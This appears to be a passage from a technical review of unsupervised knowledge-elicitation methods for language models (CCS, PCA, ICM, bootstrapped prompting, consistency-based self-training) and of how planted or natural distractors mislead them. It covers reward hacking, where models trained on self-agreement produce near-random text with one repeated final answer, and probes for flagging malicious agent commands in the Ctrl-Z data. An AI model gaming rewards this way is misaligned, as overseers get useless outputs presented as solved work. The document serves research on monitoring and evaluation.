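On DBpedia, by contrast, the right answer lay along the top principal component and the planted word along the second. PCA and k-means did well on the right answers, while CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the word, as the ridge between two features would produce. The planted words were the same as before, so a distractor misleads these methods only if it is more prominent than the truth.

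With T5-11B, all the unsupervised methods were near chance on DBpedia, whereas logistic regression solved the task. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the activations encoded the answer linearly, but not prominently enough for the unsupervised methods to find it. Logistic regression's success is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they measured it on its own training data, where a linear classifier with enough dimensions can fit any labels.

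### How a probe can read a word that both texts share

These results puzzled some readers, because a probe that depended only on the last word would give both texts of a pair the same output and so have a high consistency loss. It also could not predict the word, because its averaged answer would always be exactly one half.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, explained that the probe detects whether the last word matches the answer word. The table compares the two possibilities. It counts "Banana" with "positive" and "Shed" with "negative" as matches.

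| Last word | Answer in the text | Output if the probe reads the word | Output if the probe reads the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 1 | 1 |
| Banana | negative | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | positive | 0 | 0 |
| Shed | negative | 0 | 1 |

In the last column, each pair has one output of 1 and one of 0, so the loss is zero. The averaged answer is 1 for every "Banana" question and 0 for every "Shed" question. This is the probe from the first theorem, with h labelling each question by its planted word.

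Logicians call such a combination an exclusive or, or XOR, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. A linear probe can't compute an XOR from separate directions for the last word and the answer word, so the model must already have a direction for the combination. Sam Marks, who had raised the puzzle, found it implausible that a model would store something so useless and tried to disprove it, but his experiments in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) supported Shah.

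Marks used true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Marks trained supervised linear probes on activations from LLaMA-2-13B to detect whether a text contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not" (the XOR of the two features). A probe with access only to the two separate features could reach 75% accuracy by answering yes whenever at least one of the words is present, which is right for three of the four combinations. In every case that Marks tried, including texts that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", a probe detected the XOR perfectly or almost perfectly.

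In one further test, Marks split the statements into those with and without a negation and subtracted each group's mean activation from that group, as CCS does with the "Yes" and "No" texts. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the XOR of "not" and "Alice". In another test, Marks shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. Probes could still detect the separate words, but they no longer beat the 75% baseline on the XOR. The ability to detect the XOR therefore seems to come from the model's training and not just from the large number of dimensions.

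A researcher commenting on Marks's post could not reproduce the effect. Using another model and Amazon reviews, they reported over 90% accuracy on each separate feature but at most 75% on the features' XOR, which is no better than the baseline. It is also unclear why models would store XORs. They may be a by-product of the model computing one feature slightly differently when the other is present, rather than something useful to later layers.

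XOR directions appear to be weak. In Marks's data, "not" lay along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth component onwards. CCS can still find a weak direction because normalisation and the consistency loss remove the stronger directions for the answer word and the planted word. More normalisation would not obviously help, because truth is itself a match with the answer word, so a procedure that removed all such matches would also remove truth.

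Marks worried that N features might produce about 2ᴺ combinations if models also store XORs of XORs. Shah thought it more likely that models store mainly XORs of two features. Only combinations that involve the answer word can differ between the two texts of a pair, so if Shah is right, each yes-or-no property of a question adds one possible distractor.

### A character with an opinion

Few real datasets have random words at the end of each question, so Farquhar and colleagues next used a person's opinion instead. Their prompt describes Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. They follow each review with either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. They then add the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

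On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. This time the CCS runs did not split into two groups. The other datasets and the other Chinchilla layers tested mostly gave similar results.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that they do not know whether the probes detect what Alice believes. A probe could instead detect whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt are the same word. That comparison needs no representation of Alice, and it gives the same output on every text as detecting her belief would. Repeating the opinion doesn't separate the two explanations, because each repetition also adds another copy of the word. A control prompt that mentioned "positive" or "negative" without attributing an opinion to anyone would be more informative.

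The prompt's wording also makes Alice's opinion a reasonable thing to predict. If everyone copies Alice, the person who says "I think it is" will probably copy her too. A model trained to predict text should expect that person to give Alice's opinion whatever the review says, so the probe may have detected which ending is more likely. That ending's likelihood would still be the wrong concept for a user who wants the review's sentiment, but it would not be a false belief. One reader went further, objecting that a model like Chinchilla, which has learned only to predict text, may have no view of its own to discover. One of the authors agreed that the lack of models trained to act as agents was a significant limitation of the experiments.

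### A character who is wrong about companies

The prompt in the third experiment states no opinion on the question itself. It shows Alice answering three example questions about the topics of short texts, then gives a new text, followed by "Alice says" and one of the two choices. Alice answers all the examples correctly in the ordinary version. In the modified version, she gets both examples about companies wrong, and the prompt explains that she opposes capitalism and avoids the answer "Company".

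Farquhar and colleagues made half the texts about companies and spread the other half over the remaining thirteen topics. They chose each probe's sign using only those thirteen, to see whether its answers about companies were reversed.

With the ordinary prompt, accuracy on Chinchilla was high for companies and for other topics. With the modified prompt, CCS stayed accurate on the other topics, but its results for companies had two peaks, and almost half of the runs gave Alice's wrong answers. Whether the answers reversed on this one topic depended on the seed. PCA and k-means still gave the right answers about companies. In the two-number example, a near-even split between seeds corresponds to two features of about equal strength, and PCA would then always find the slightly stronger one. The real activations may be more complicated, but a plot of them shows four clusters, divided by the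 right choice and by whether the text is about a company.

If all fourteen topics were equally common, a probe that was perfect except on companies would still score 93%.

The target concept is ambiguous here too. The last line of the prompt is about what Alice says, and Alice avoids saying "Company", so the wrong topic is the correct completion of that line. In the runs that followed Alice, the probe may have tracked whether the text as written is true, and in the other runs, whether the stated topic is correct. CCS gives users no way to specify which of the two they want.

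### The instruction-tuned model

T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL have the same architecture and size, so a comparison between them gives some idea of what instruction tuning changes.

| Change to the prompt | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" | Learned the word on film reviews and BoolQ, with lower accuracies than Chinchilla | More resistant, but some CCS runs learned the word |
| Alice's stated opinion | One mention was enough to mislead the probes | Misled after several mentions, with CCS results more two-peaked |
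| Alice avoids "Company" | CCS was about 60% accurate on other topics and much better on companies, with either prompt | High accuracy on all topics, with either prompt |

Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning makes the activations more robust. The comparison supports this, but it involves only one pair of models, and repeating Alice's opinion eventually produced the same failure. They didn't test whether a more emphatic prompt about companies would also have caused it. On that task, the top principal component of T5-FLAN-XXL separated the two choices, and a weaker one separated companies from other topics. They thought this order was partly luck.

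### Three ways to ask the same question

The fourth experiment has no planted distractor. Farquhar and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, each with a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. They compared this plain prompt with two longer ones. The "literal" prompt adds instructions to take the question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt adds that a Professor Smith was given these same instructions. Farquhar and colleagues copied the added text word for word from the original TruthfulQA paper, so they had not designed it to produce a particular result.

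On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and improved with both longer prompts, most for PCA and k-means. The literal prompt helped too, so the improvement did not depend on the professor. The differences were less systematic on the other two models, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance with every prompt.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions should make no difference to a method that detects knowledge. That seems too strong, since the instructions might help the model work out the truth more clearly, which should improve a method that detects truth. The experiment also can't show which concept the probes learned under the plain prompt, because there was no second property to score them against. In practice, the choice of prompt matters, and nobody can compare prompts by accuracy without labels. Using several prompt templates at once, as Burns and colleagues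 had, made little difference in a separate check on film reviews, BoolQ and DBpedia.

### Maths problems with a misleading hint

The planted distractors in these experiments were crude, and most of the models were old. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues built a wider set of tests using Llama 3.1, mostly the version with 8 billion parameters. Part of the same team had earlier reported good results for simple unsupervised methods, but *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* notes that those tests used favourable data, which was roughly balanced, had no common feature more salient than truth, and had an objective answer to every question. The new tests remove these conditions one at a time.

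They compared CCS and PCA with several other methods:

- Random probes and zero-shot prompting served as baselines.
- Bootstrapped few-shot prompting puts labelled examples in the prompt, but the labels are the model's own predictions from the previous round.
- Easy-to-hard probes learn from an easy labelled set, here statements about which of two numbers is larger.
- Supervised probes and prompts with correct labels served as ceilings.

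They also tried ensembles and mixed training, which helped in some tests but not reliably.

The first tests use GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Each prompt shows a problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model has to judge whether the first is better than the second. Canavan and colleagues then gave one of the two solutions, chosen at random, one of three extra features:

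| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's answer that agrees with one solution (sycophancy) | A drop of more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points of the original |
| Past or future tense instead of the present | Within 2 points of the original |

They think the differences reflect how salient each feature is to the model. The ranking is plausible, but they infer salience from the drops in accuracy, so those drops cannot independently confirm the ranking.

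The professor's hint is much milder than Alice's opinion. The prompt contains the words "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by a number. Because the hint doesn't contain "True" or "False", a probe can't follow it by checking whether the same answer word occurs twice, as it could with the Alice prompt. The probe could still follow the hint by finding which solution contains the professor's number, which doesn't require any idea of what the professor believes.

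### Two natural properties in one dataset

Other datasets already have a second property. LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, and Canavan and colleagues used two uncorrelated sets of labels for them, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. They changed the prompt to specify which of the two the model should judge.

When the prompt was about political leaning, all the methods agreed more with the political labels, as they should have. When it was about factual correctness, the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods still agreed more with the political labels, except for ensembles of PCA probes. The easy-to-hard probe failed even though it had some correct labels, which were about numbers and had nothing to do with politics.

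Part of the problem may be that the model does not know the facts. Many political claims depend on particular figures or events that a model with 8 billion parameters may be unable to check, while the wording of a statement often reveals its political leaning. If so, there may be no strong truth feature for a probe to find, but a user would still receive answers about politics rather than facts.

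Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites, allows a similar test with toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers of every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting agreed with the toxicity labels about as much as with the explicitness labels, or more. Bootstrapped prompting, however, failed on LIAR, where the PCA ensembles succeeded.

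These results also bear on the XOR puzzle. A probe trained on contrast pairs can predict political leaning from a prompt about facts only if it finds a direction for whether the leaning matches the word "True" or "False" at the end. Models therefore seem to represent such matches for properties the prompt did not ask about, even when no researcher has planted a distractor.

### Unbalanced data

Normalisation should remove the information about truth if the right answer is always the same. Canavan and colleagues tested this by varying the share of correct solutions in a GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse when trained on only correct solutions than on balanced data. When trained on only incorrect solutions, they did as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers.

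A possible explanation is that wrong solutions differ in how clearly wrong they are. Suppose that falsehood adds −1 times the truth vector to half of the wrong solutions' activations and −3 times the same vector to the other half. Subtracting the mean of −2 leaves +1 and −1, so a probe can still find variation along the truth direction. If correct solutions all look about equally correct, subtracting their mean leaves much less variation. Canavan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

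The second test, Ctrl-Z, is closer to a security application. In each example, an AI agent, GPT-4o mini, carries out a harmless task in a sequence of ten computer commands. In the unsafe examples, it also downloads and runs a dummy malware file. The training sets contained 50%, 99% or 100% safe examples.

When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an area under the ROC curve above 0.75. The imbalance could not affect this probe because it does not use the task's training set. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the smaller one, compared with 0.75 for CCS trained on balanced data with the smaller model.

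Rare malicious examples are hard for methods that look for variance, because the feature that separates them from the rest varies little. If a share q of the examples is malicious, a feature with values of +1 and −1 has a variance of 4q(1 − q), which is 1 for a balanced set but only 0.04 when q is 1%. At 1%, a distractor that splits the data evenly can match the feature's variance with only a fifth of its strength.

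The unsupervised methods did poorly on Ctrl-Z even with balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same experiments, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths overall, so a probe that followed length would have learned little about safety. The dataset may also be easier than a real case, because 58% of the safe sequences contain at least one command from a weaker model and none of the malicious ones do.

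### Questions without a factual answer

CCS rewards confidence on every question, including those with no right answer. Canavan and colleagues used the larger Llama model and mixed GSM8K solutions with political statements about what people or governments should do. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect solutions low and political statements in between.

They measured this with a relative confidence, where G stands for the scores on maths, P for the scores on politics and X for an equal mixture of the two:

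relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

Var(X) = ½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²

Here μ_G and μ_P are the two mean scores. The result is close to 1 if the political statements all score near the average for maths, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. It falls below 0.5 if the political scores vary more than the maths scores, or if the method mainly separates maths from politics.

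All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods scored below 60%, including some with an area under the ROC curve above 0.8 on the maths problems. If the two means are equal, a score below 60% implies that the political scores vary at least two thirds as much as the maths scores. So a method can rank maths solutions well and still give similarly confident scores to matters of opinion.

CCS was distracted mainly by the source of each example, and mostly separated the maths problems from the political statements. This failure was largely due to the artificial mixture, since few real datasets combine school maths with political opinion. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well, but Canavan and colleagues report that it ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, which could also happen in a dataset of political questions alone.

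### Planted and natural distractors

A researcher who plants a distractor knows in advance which wrong answers it could lead a probe to give. If a CCS run predicts "Banana" or "Shed" with 100% accuracy, it has learned that distinction, or one that matches it on every question, rather than just failing to learn the truth. These experiments show that linear probes can settle on wrong labellings in practice, which the two theorems left open. They give little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researcher chooses how strong the distractor is, and the same method can look fragile with a professor's hint but robust with a change of tense.

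LIAR and Civil Comments show that strong distractors also occur in text that people wrote for other purposes, and that a probe often learns them even when the prompt names the target concept. But the cause of a poor result is harder to establish with such text, because the model may also lack the relevant knowledge, or the target and the distractor may overlap. Natural distractors are also visible only where someone has labelled them. LIAR came with political labels, but a user who had only the statements would have seen a confident set of answers and no sign that they reflected politics.

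## Searching for consistent labels instead of a direction

CCS and principal component analysis search for a direction in the activations and derive the labels from it. A newer method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the labels themselves and doesn't use the activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues designed it for pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, 2025). ICM uses the model's predictions to measure how well a set of labels fits together. The user then treats the resulting labels as ordinary training data, either putting them in a prompt as examples or fine-tuning the model on them (training its weights further).

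### Scoring a set of labels

ICM presents each question as a claim followed by "I think this Claim is", so that the label is the next word, "True" or "False". To score a labelled dataset D, it hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. The sum of the logarithms is called mutual predictability:

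P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The sum is close to its maximum of zero when every label is easy to guess from the rest. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels express a single concept.

A dataset in which every label is "True" can also score well, because the model only has to copy. ICM therefore counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, I(D), and subtracts that number:

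U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

The weight α is usually 50. Under the rules for contradictions, two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be true, nor can both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A".

Trying every labelling is impossible for more than a few questions, so ICM uses a version of simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts a worse result early on to avoid getting stuck:

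1. Give eight claims random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, preferably one with a logical link to a claim that already has a label. The search may also return to a labelled claim and correct it.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more likely in view of the current labels.
4. If this contradicts another label, compare the consistent options for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
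5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, keep it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

Each new label adds a negative term to P(D), so even a good label usually lowers U a little. By these formulas, a label with 90% probability that leaves the other probabilities unchanged lowers U by 5.3. The search would keep it 59% of the time at the first step but only 5% at the hundredth. This helps explain why Wen and colleagues sometimes reduced α to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels.

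### Four claims about honesty and hacking

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests (automatic checks of a program) is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. There are 16 ways to label these claims, but only four satisfy the consistency rule, which requires opposite labels within each pair.

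Made-up numbers can show how mutual predictability ranks those four. Suppose the labels have two possible readings. In the normal reading, "True" marks the claims that the model classifies as true, and in the reversed reading it marks the others. Before seeing any labels, the model gives the normal reading a probability of 95%. Under either reading, it gives each label an 80% probability of fitting. It updates on the three visible labels by Bayes' rule and then predicts the hidden one.

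| Lying | Honesty | Hacking | Correct code | Probabilities of the hidden labels | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | True | 0.80 for all four | −0.90 |
| True | False | True | False | 0.66 for all four | −1.65 |
| False | True | True | False | 0.70, 0.70, 0.21, 0.21 | −3.87 |
| True | False | False | True | 0.21, 0.21, 0.70, 0.70 | −3.87 |

The first two rows are exact reverses of each other, so the symmetric CCS loss would give them the same value. Here the first row scores better because the model has already learned something about what "harmless" and "True" mean.

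For an ideal learner, this advantage disappears as the dataset grows. With 20 labels, the 19 visible ones would make a reversal so obvious that the learner would predict each hidden label with a probability of almost exactly 0.80, whether or not the labels were reversed. ICM's ability to find the right sign in a large dataset therefore depends on real models predicting reversed labels less well than an ideal learner would.

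### Results against correct labels and CCS

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on labels from several sources and measured accuracy on new questions. In Alpaca, the third dataset, the task is to judge which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless, and the training labels come from crowdworkers.

| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 92.0% | 78.1% | – |
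| Fine-tuning on crowdworkers' labels | – | – | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning on ICM labels | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels | 81.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| CCS probe | 63.0% | 67.0% | 53.0% |

Training on ICM's labels scored within about a point of training on correct labels on the first two datasets. CCS did much worse, even though its figures are for the best layer and the better sign. But CCS trains a linear probe on fixed activations, while the other methods in the table train the model itself, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from a better way of choosing labels.

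ICM also did well at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task people find hard. Its accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 80.5% for correct labels and about 60% for human annotators.

In another test, Wen and colleagues replaced the ICM labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, and the results were worse. They suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors form a pattern consistent with that understanding, which makes them less harmful in this test but perhaps harder to notice.

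### Bad starts, missing rules and poems about the sun

ICM begins with eight random labels, so a run could start with all eight wrong. Wen and colleagues tried correct, random and entirely wrong starting labels on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Random labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation, and wrong labels caused only a moderate drop. The ideal learner in the four-claim example would have treated eight wrong labels as evidence that "True" and "False" were swapped, and labeled the remaining claims that way. Llama seems to be more strongly biased toward the usual meaning of "True" than that learner.

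For TruthfulQA, however, the consistency rule came from the correct labels, according to *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Two answers to a question must have the same label exactly when their correct labels match. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong, so the rule makes them all true or all false. Four different cities can't all be the biggest, so "all false" will probably be more predictable to the model. The rule therefore leaks information about which answers share a label, and in cases like this it also helps determine the sign, which weakens the evidence from the all-wrong start.

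The leak probably doesn't explain most of ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA, because results were only moderately worse when Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule. On Alpaca, the search almost always gave every claim the same label without the rule. The rule matters most where the model's predictions about individual claims are weak and copying is the easiest way to make labels predictable.

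Wen and colleagues also built a task that they expected ICM to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. A rule based on a single word should be easy to infer from examples, so labelling by "sun" might score highly once enough of those labels are in place. But a search that starts from a few random labels and the model's usual judgements of poems is unlikely to get there. The final labels may still have been highly coherent, but based on some other quality of the poems.

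### Simpler ways to get similar labels

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter. Their main alternative, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, never scores a complete set of labels:

1. The model labels a random subset of the questions without any examples.
2. A prompt shows eight of these questions with the predicted labels, half "True" and half "False", and the model uses it to label a new subset.
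3. The new predictions become the examples in a longer prompt, with 32 or 128 questions.

A consistent version also repairs contradictions after each round. For a maths problem, it marks the solution with the highest truth score as true, along with all solutions that reach the same number, and marks the rest as false. (If no solution has a positive score, all of them become false.)

Even prompts with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Random labels carry no information about which labelling is right, so this part of the gain must come from showing the model the format and the kind of task. Bootstrapping with consistency recovered 83% to 100% of the gap, and fine-tuning with the same method recovered 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap for fine-tuned models. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data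 from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points. The unsupervised methods gained less, and some fell to nearly chance within one or two passes over the data.

They had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. They had confirmed the settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers told them of similar problems. A user without known labels to check against wouldn't know when to stop such a run. ICM is also slow, because it has to recheck all its labels whenever it considers a new one. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four high-end chips, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

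### Does mutual predictability solve the problem of many solutions?

Farquhar and colleagues object that many prominent features satisfy logical consistency. Wen and colleagues cite this objection and say that mutual predictability addresses it. Mutual predictability does exclude most of the labellings that the two CCS theorems allow. If labels are assigned by coin toss, the other labels don't help the model guess a hidden one, so each hidden label has a probability of about one half and 1,000 of them score −693. A labelling can score much higher only if it has a pattern that the model can recognise.

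Many wrong labellings have such a pattern. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 political statements. The model predicts each hidden label with a probability of 0.95 if the labels follow political leaning, but only 0.70 if they follow the facts. The labels for leaning then score −51 and the correct factual labels score −357. The size of the activations affects which answers CCS finds. It doesn't matter here, but the model's confidence has a similar effect. The correct labels are at a disadvantage when the model can't easily predict them, which is probably the case for many of the difficult questions for which people want unsupervised methods. When Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapped prompting, a close relative of ICM, on political statements, it followed political leaning instead of facts.

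Fabien Roger, a co-author of the ICM paper, also tried a version of ICM for linear probes, which searches for consistent labels that a probe can predict on questions left out of its training. It almost matched supervised probes on most datasets. But in a later comment on the forum post *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Roger reported being "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing", because CCS did about as well as this probe. Both methods reward a wide margin between the two classes, and both need labels to decide which class means "true". ICM's ability to tell true from false therefore seems to come from the words in the prompt and not from mutual predictability alone.

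Another commenter who was replicating ICM found that the consistency rules and task words such as "truthfulness" mattered more. They also ran ICM on a set of moral dilemmas and compared the result to principal component analysis, because ICM seemed to pick out a major source of variation.

The view that ICM replaces one kind of salience with another is therefore largely right. ICM does have an advantage over CCS, because the prompt can name the target concept and the model can interpret the name. This makes ICM more likely to settle on labels for the target, but it can still settle on labels for another concept that the model predicts more easily.

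### The pretrained model as a prior over answer sets

A theory of why such methods work came in 2026 from Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They treat the pretrained model as a prior, a probability distribution over complete sets of answers. The coherence of a set is the logarithm of its probability when the model gives the answers one after another:

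χ = Σ log₂ p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

ICM instead scores a set of answers by predicting each one from all the others, including later ones. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two scores usually favour similar sets when there are many questions. They also show that simple bootstrapping can approximate coherence optimization, and that debate between two copies of a model, each revising its argument in response to the other, is an exact case of it.

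In their example, someone puts mayonnaise on burgers with probability 0.30, mustard with probability 0.35, and something else with probability 0.35. The probabilities for fries are the same, with ketchup instead of mustard. Mayonnaise is the least likely choice for either food. But people who use it on one always use it on the other, so "mayonnaise on both" has a probability of 0.30, compared with 0.175 for each of the other four possible pairs. Coherence optimization therefore selects mayonnaise for both, whereas answering each question separately would not.

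The main result, Theorem 5.5, applies to a user who has N labelled examples as well as unlabelled questions. This user chooses the answers that best balance accuracy on the labelled examples against a penalty for answer sets that take many bits to describe under some prior. The theorem establishes which prior gives the highest value of a particular lower bound on accuracy. It is the one closest to the distribution that produces the right answers, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best such prior available in practice. (The printed bound adds an entropy term that the proof should subtract, but this doesn't affect which prior is best.)

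Qiu and colleagues point out that the method with the best lower bound may not be the best in typical cases, and that they have not compared it with other penalties. The theorem assumes that log₂(1/δ), where δ is the probability that the bound fails, is much larger than the number of bits in the answer set. If 1,000 answers take half a bit each, the set takes 500 bits, and log₂(1/δ) could be 5,000. The bound then subtracts √(10,000/N) from the accuracy, where N is the number of labelled examples, so it guarantees nothing with fewer than 10,000 of them, and ICM uses none.

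In Conjecture 5.9, Qiu and colleagues propose that optimising coherence alone becomes equivalent to optimising the objective with labels if the prior has already learned from labelled data and the number of unlabelled questions is right. They assume that a model's total training loss is roughly proportional to its accuracy times the number of examples, and that averages converge as the number of questions grows, but they prove neither assumption in general. The theory therefore gives a plausible reason for ICM's success but doesn't prove that coherence without labels leads to truth.

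The theory predicts that coherence optimization may settle on false answers if the correct set is less coherent than an average set drawn from the prior, and that accuracy may suffer if the unlabelled questions cover a niche the model has learned little about. In an FAQ, Qiu and colleagues reject the criticism that the method will find any coherent falsehood, arguing that a falsehood that contradicts the pretraining data starts with a low score. They leave open whether the prior is enough to determine a unique answer.

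Their condition about the average set is too weak to rule out a distractor. In the political example, suppose the model initially considers it a thousand times more likely that the labels are about facts than about leaning. The correct factual labels then have a log probability of about −357 (in natural logarithms), and an average set drawn from the model has about −611, so the condition holds easily. But the labels for leaning have a higher log probability than either, about −58. The thousandfold difference in initial probability adds only 6.9 to the log probability of the factual labels relative to those for leaning, and after 23 statements the labels for leaning are more probable.

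The experimental evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to hard maths problems, then scored them with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities, but related solutions supported each other more when they were honest. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, each time with the other answers in view. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis included the phrase "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues call this setup lightly cherry-picked, and it measured style rather than accuracy. Still, the answers converged on a style that nobody had requested and that only a quarter of the questions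 called for.

### Training a model to agree with itself

A related group of methods rewards a model for repeatedly giving the same answer to a question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each maths problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then made rewarded solutions more likely.

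On two sets of problems, this worked about as well at its peak as training with the correct answers. On a third, harder set, performance on test problems rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model's answers suddenly agreed with each other more. The model had begun producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an example from another model, Qwen2.5-3B. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams for a chemistry problem and the right formula for a mechanics problem, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both and received full reward.

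Agreement can also lock in a wrong answer to a single problem. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse a simplified model in which each answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it. In one version of their equations, the ratio between two answers with probabilities p and q changes as follows:

rate of log(p/q) = p − q

Hwang and Hwang prove that training almost always ends at the answer that was most common at the start, unless something keeps the model exploring alternatives. For example, if a wrong answer starts at 40% and the right one at 35%, the wrong answer pulls ahead, and its lead grows faster as it gets larger. Exploration that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer among the samples, but it preserves the order of their probabilities, so it cannot correct a wrong majority. In one version with ten possible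 answers, exploration strong enough to guarantee that no answer takes over leaves all ten equally likely.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found across several benchmarks that majority answers are wrong more often on hard problems. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-7B during training on problems from a mathematics competition. Agreement rose much faster than it did under training with correct answers, but accuracy did not rise with it.

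*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares many rewards that a model derives from its own outputs, including agreement and confidence. All of them strengthened the model's initial preferences, and performance rose and then fell. When it fell depended mainly on how well the model's confidence matched correctness before training. On small datasets, however, performance did not collapse, even when every initial majority answer was wrong.

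A wrong majority on one problem doesn't necessarily ruin the model's performance on others. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in majority-vote rewards share a component across a batch of problems. If they don't, the errors may largely cancel out in training. Errors that come from one distractor, such as political leaning, would all push the model the same way.

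## How to tell that the wrong concept was learned

Users of an unsupervised probe usually have no labels for new questions, for the right answers or for possible distractors. Several checks can still expose a wrong labelling, but they differ in how much users have to know beforehand.

| Check | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare seeds and prompts | Only the questions | That several labellings are available | A distractor that every run finds |
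| Inspect the eigenvalues | Someone to read examples | How many features separate the paired texts | A single dominant distractor |
| Alter a detail that should not matter | A suspected distractor | That the answers depend on it | Distractors nobody suspected |
| Test cases where two concepts disagree | Correct answers to those cases | Which of the two the probe follows there | A third concept that gives the same answers |
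| Train a model to answer wrongly on cue | Correct answers and a model to retrain | Whether the probe follows truth or the output | Errors that arise in other ways |
| Change the activations | Access to the model while it runs | Whether later steps depend on the direction | What the direction stands for |

### Comparing runs and prompts

The easiest check is to train the probe with many seeds and compare the answers rather than the weights, since probes with very different weights can give almost the same answers. Two runs that agree on 95% of the questions have found nearly the same labelling. So have two runs that agree on 5%, except that one has the labels swapped. Agreement near 50% means the two labellings are unrelated.

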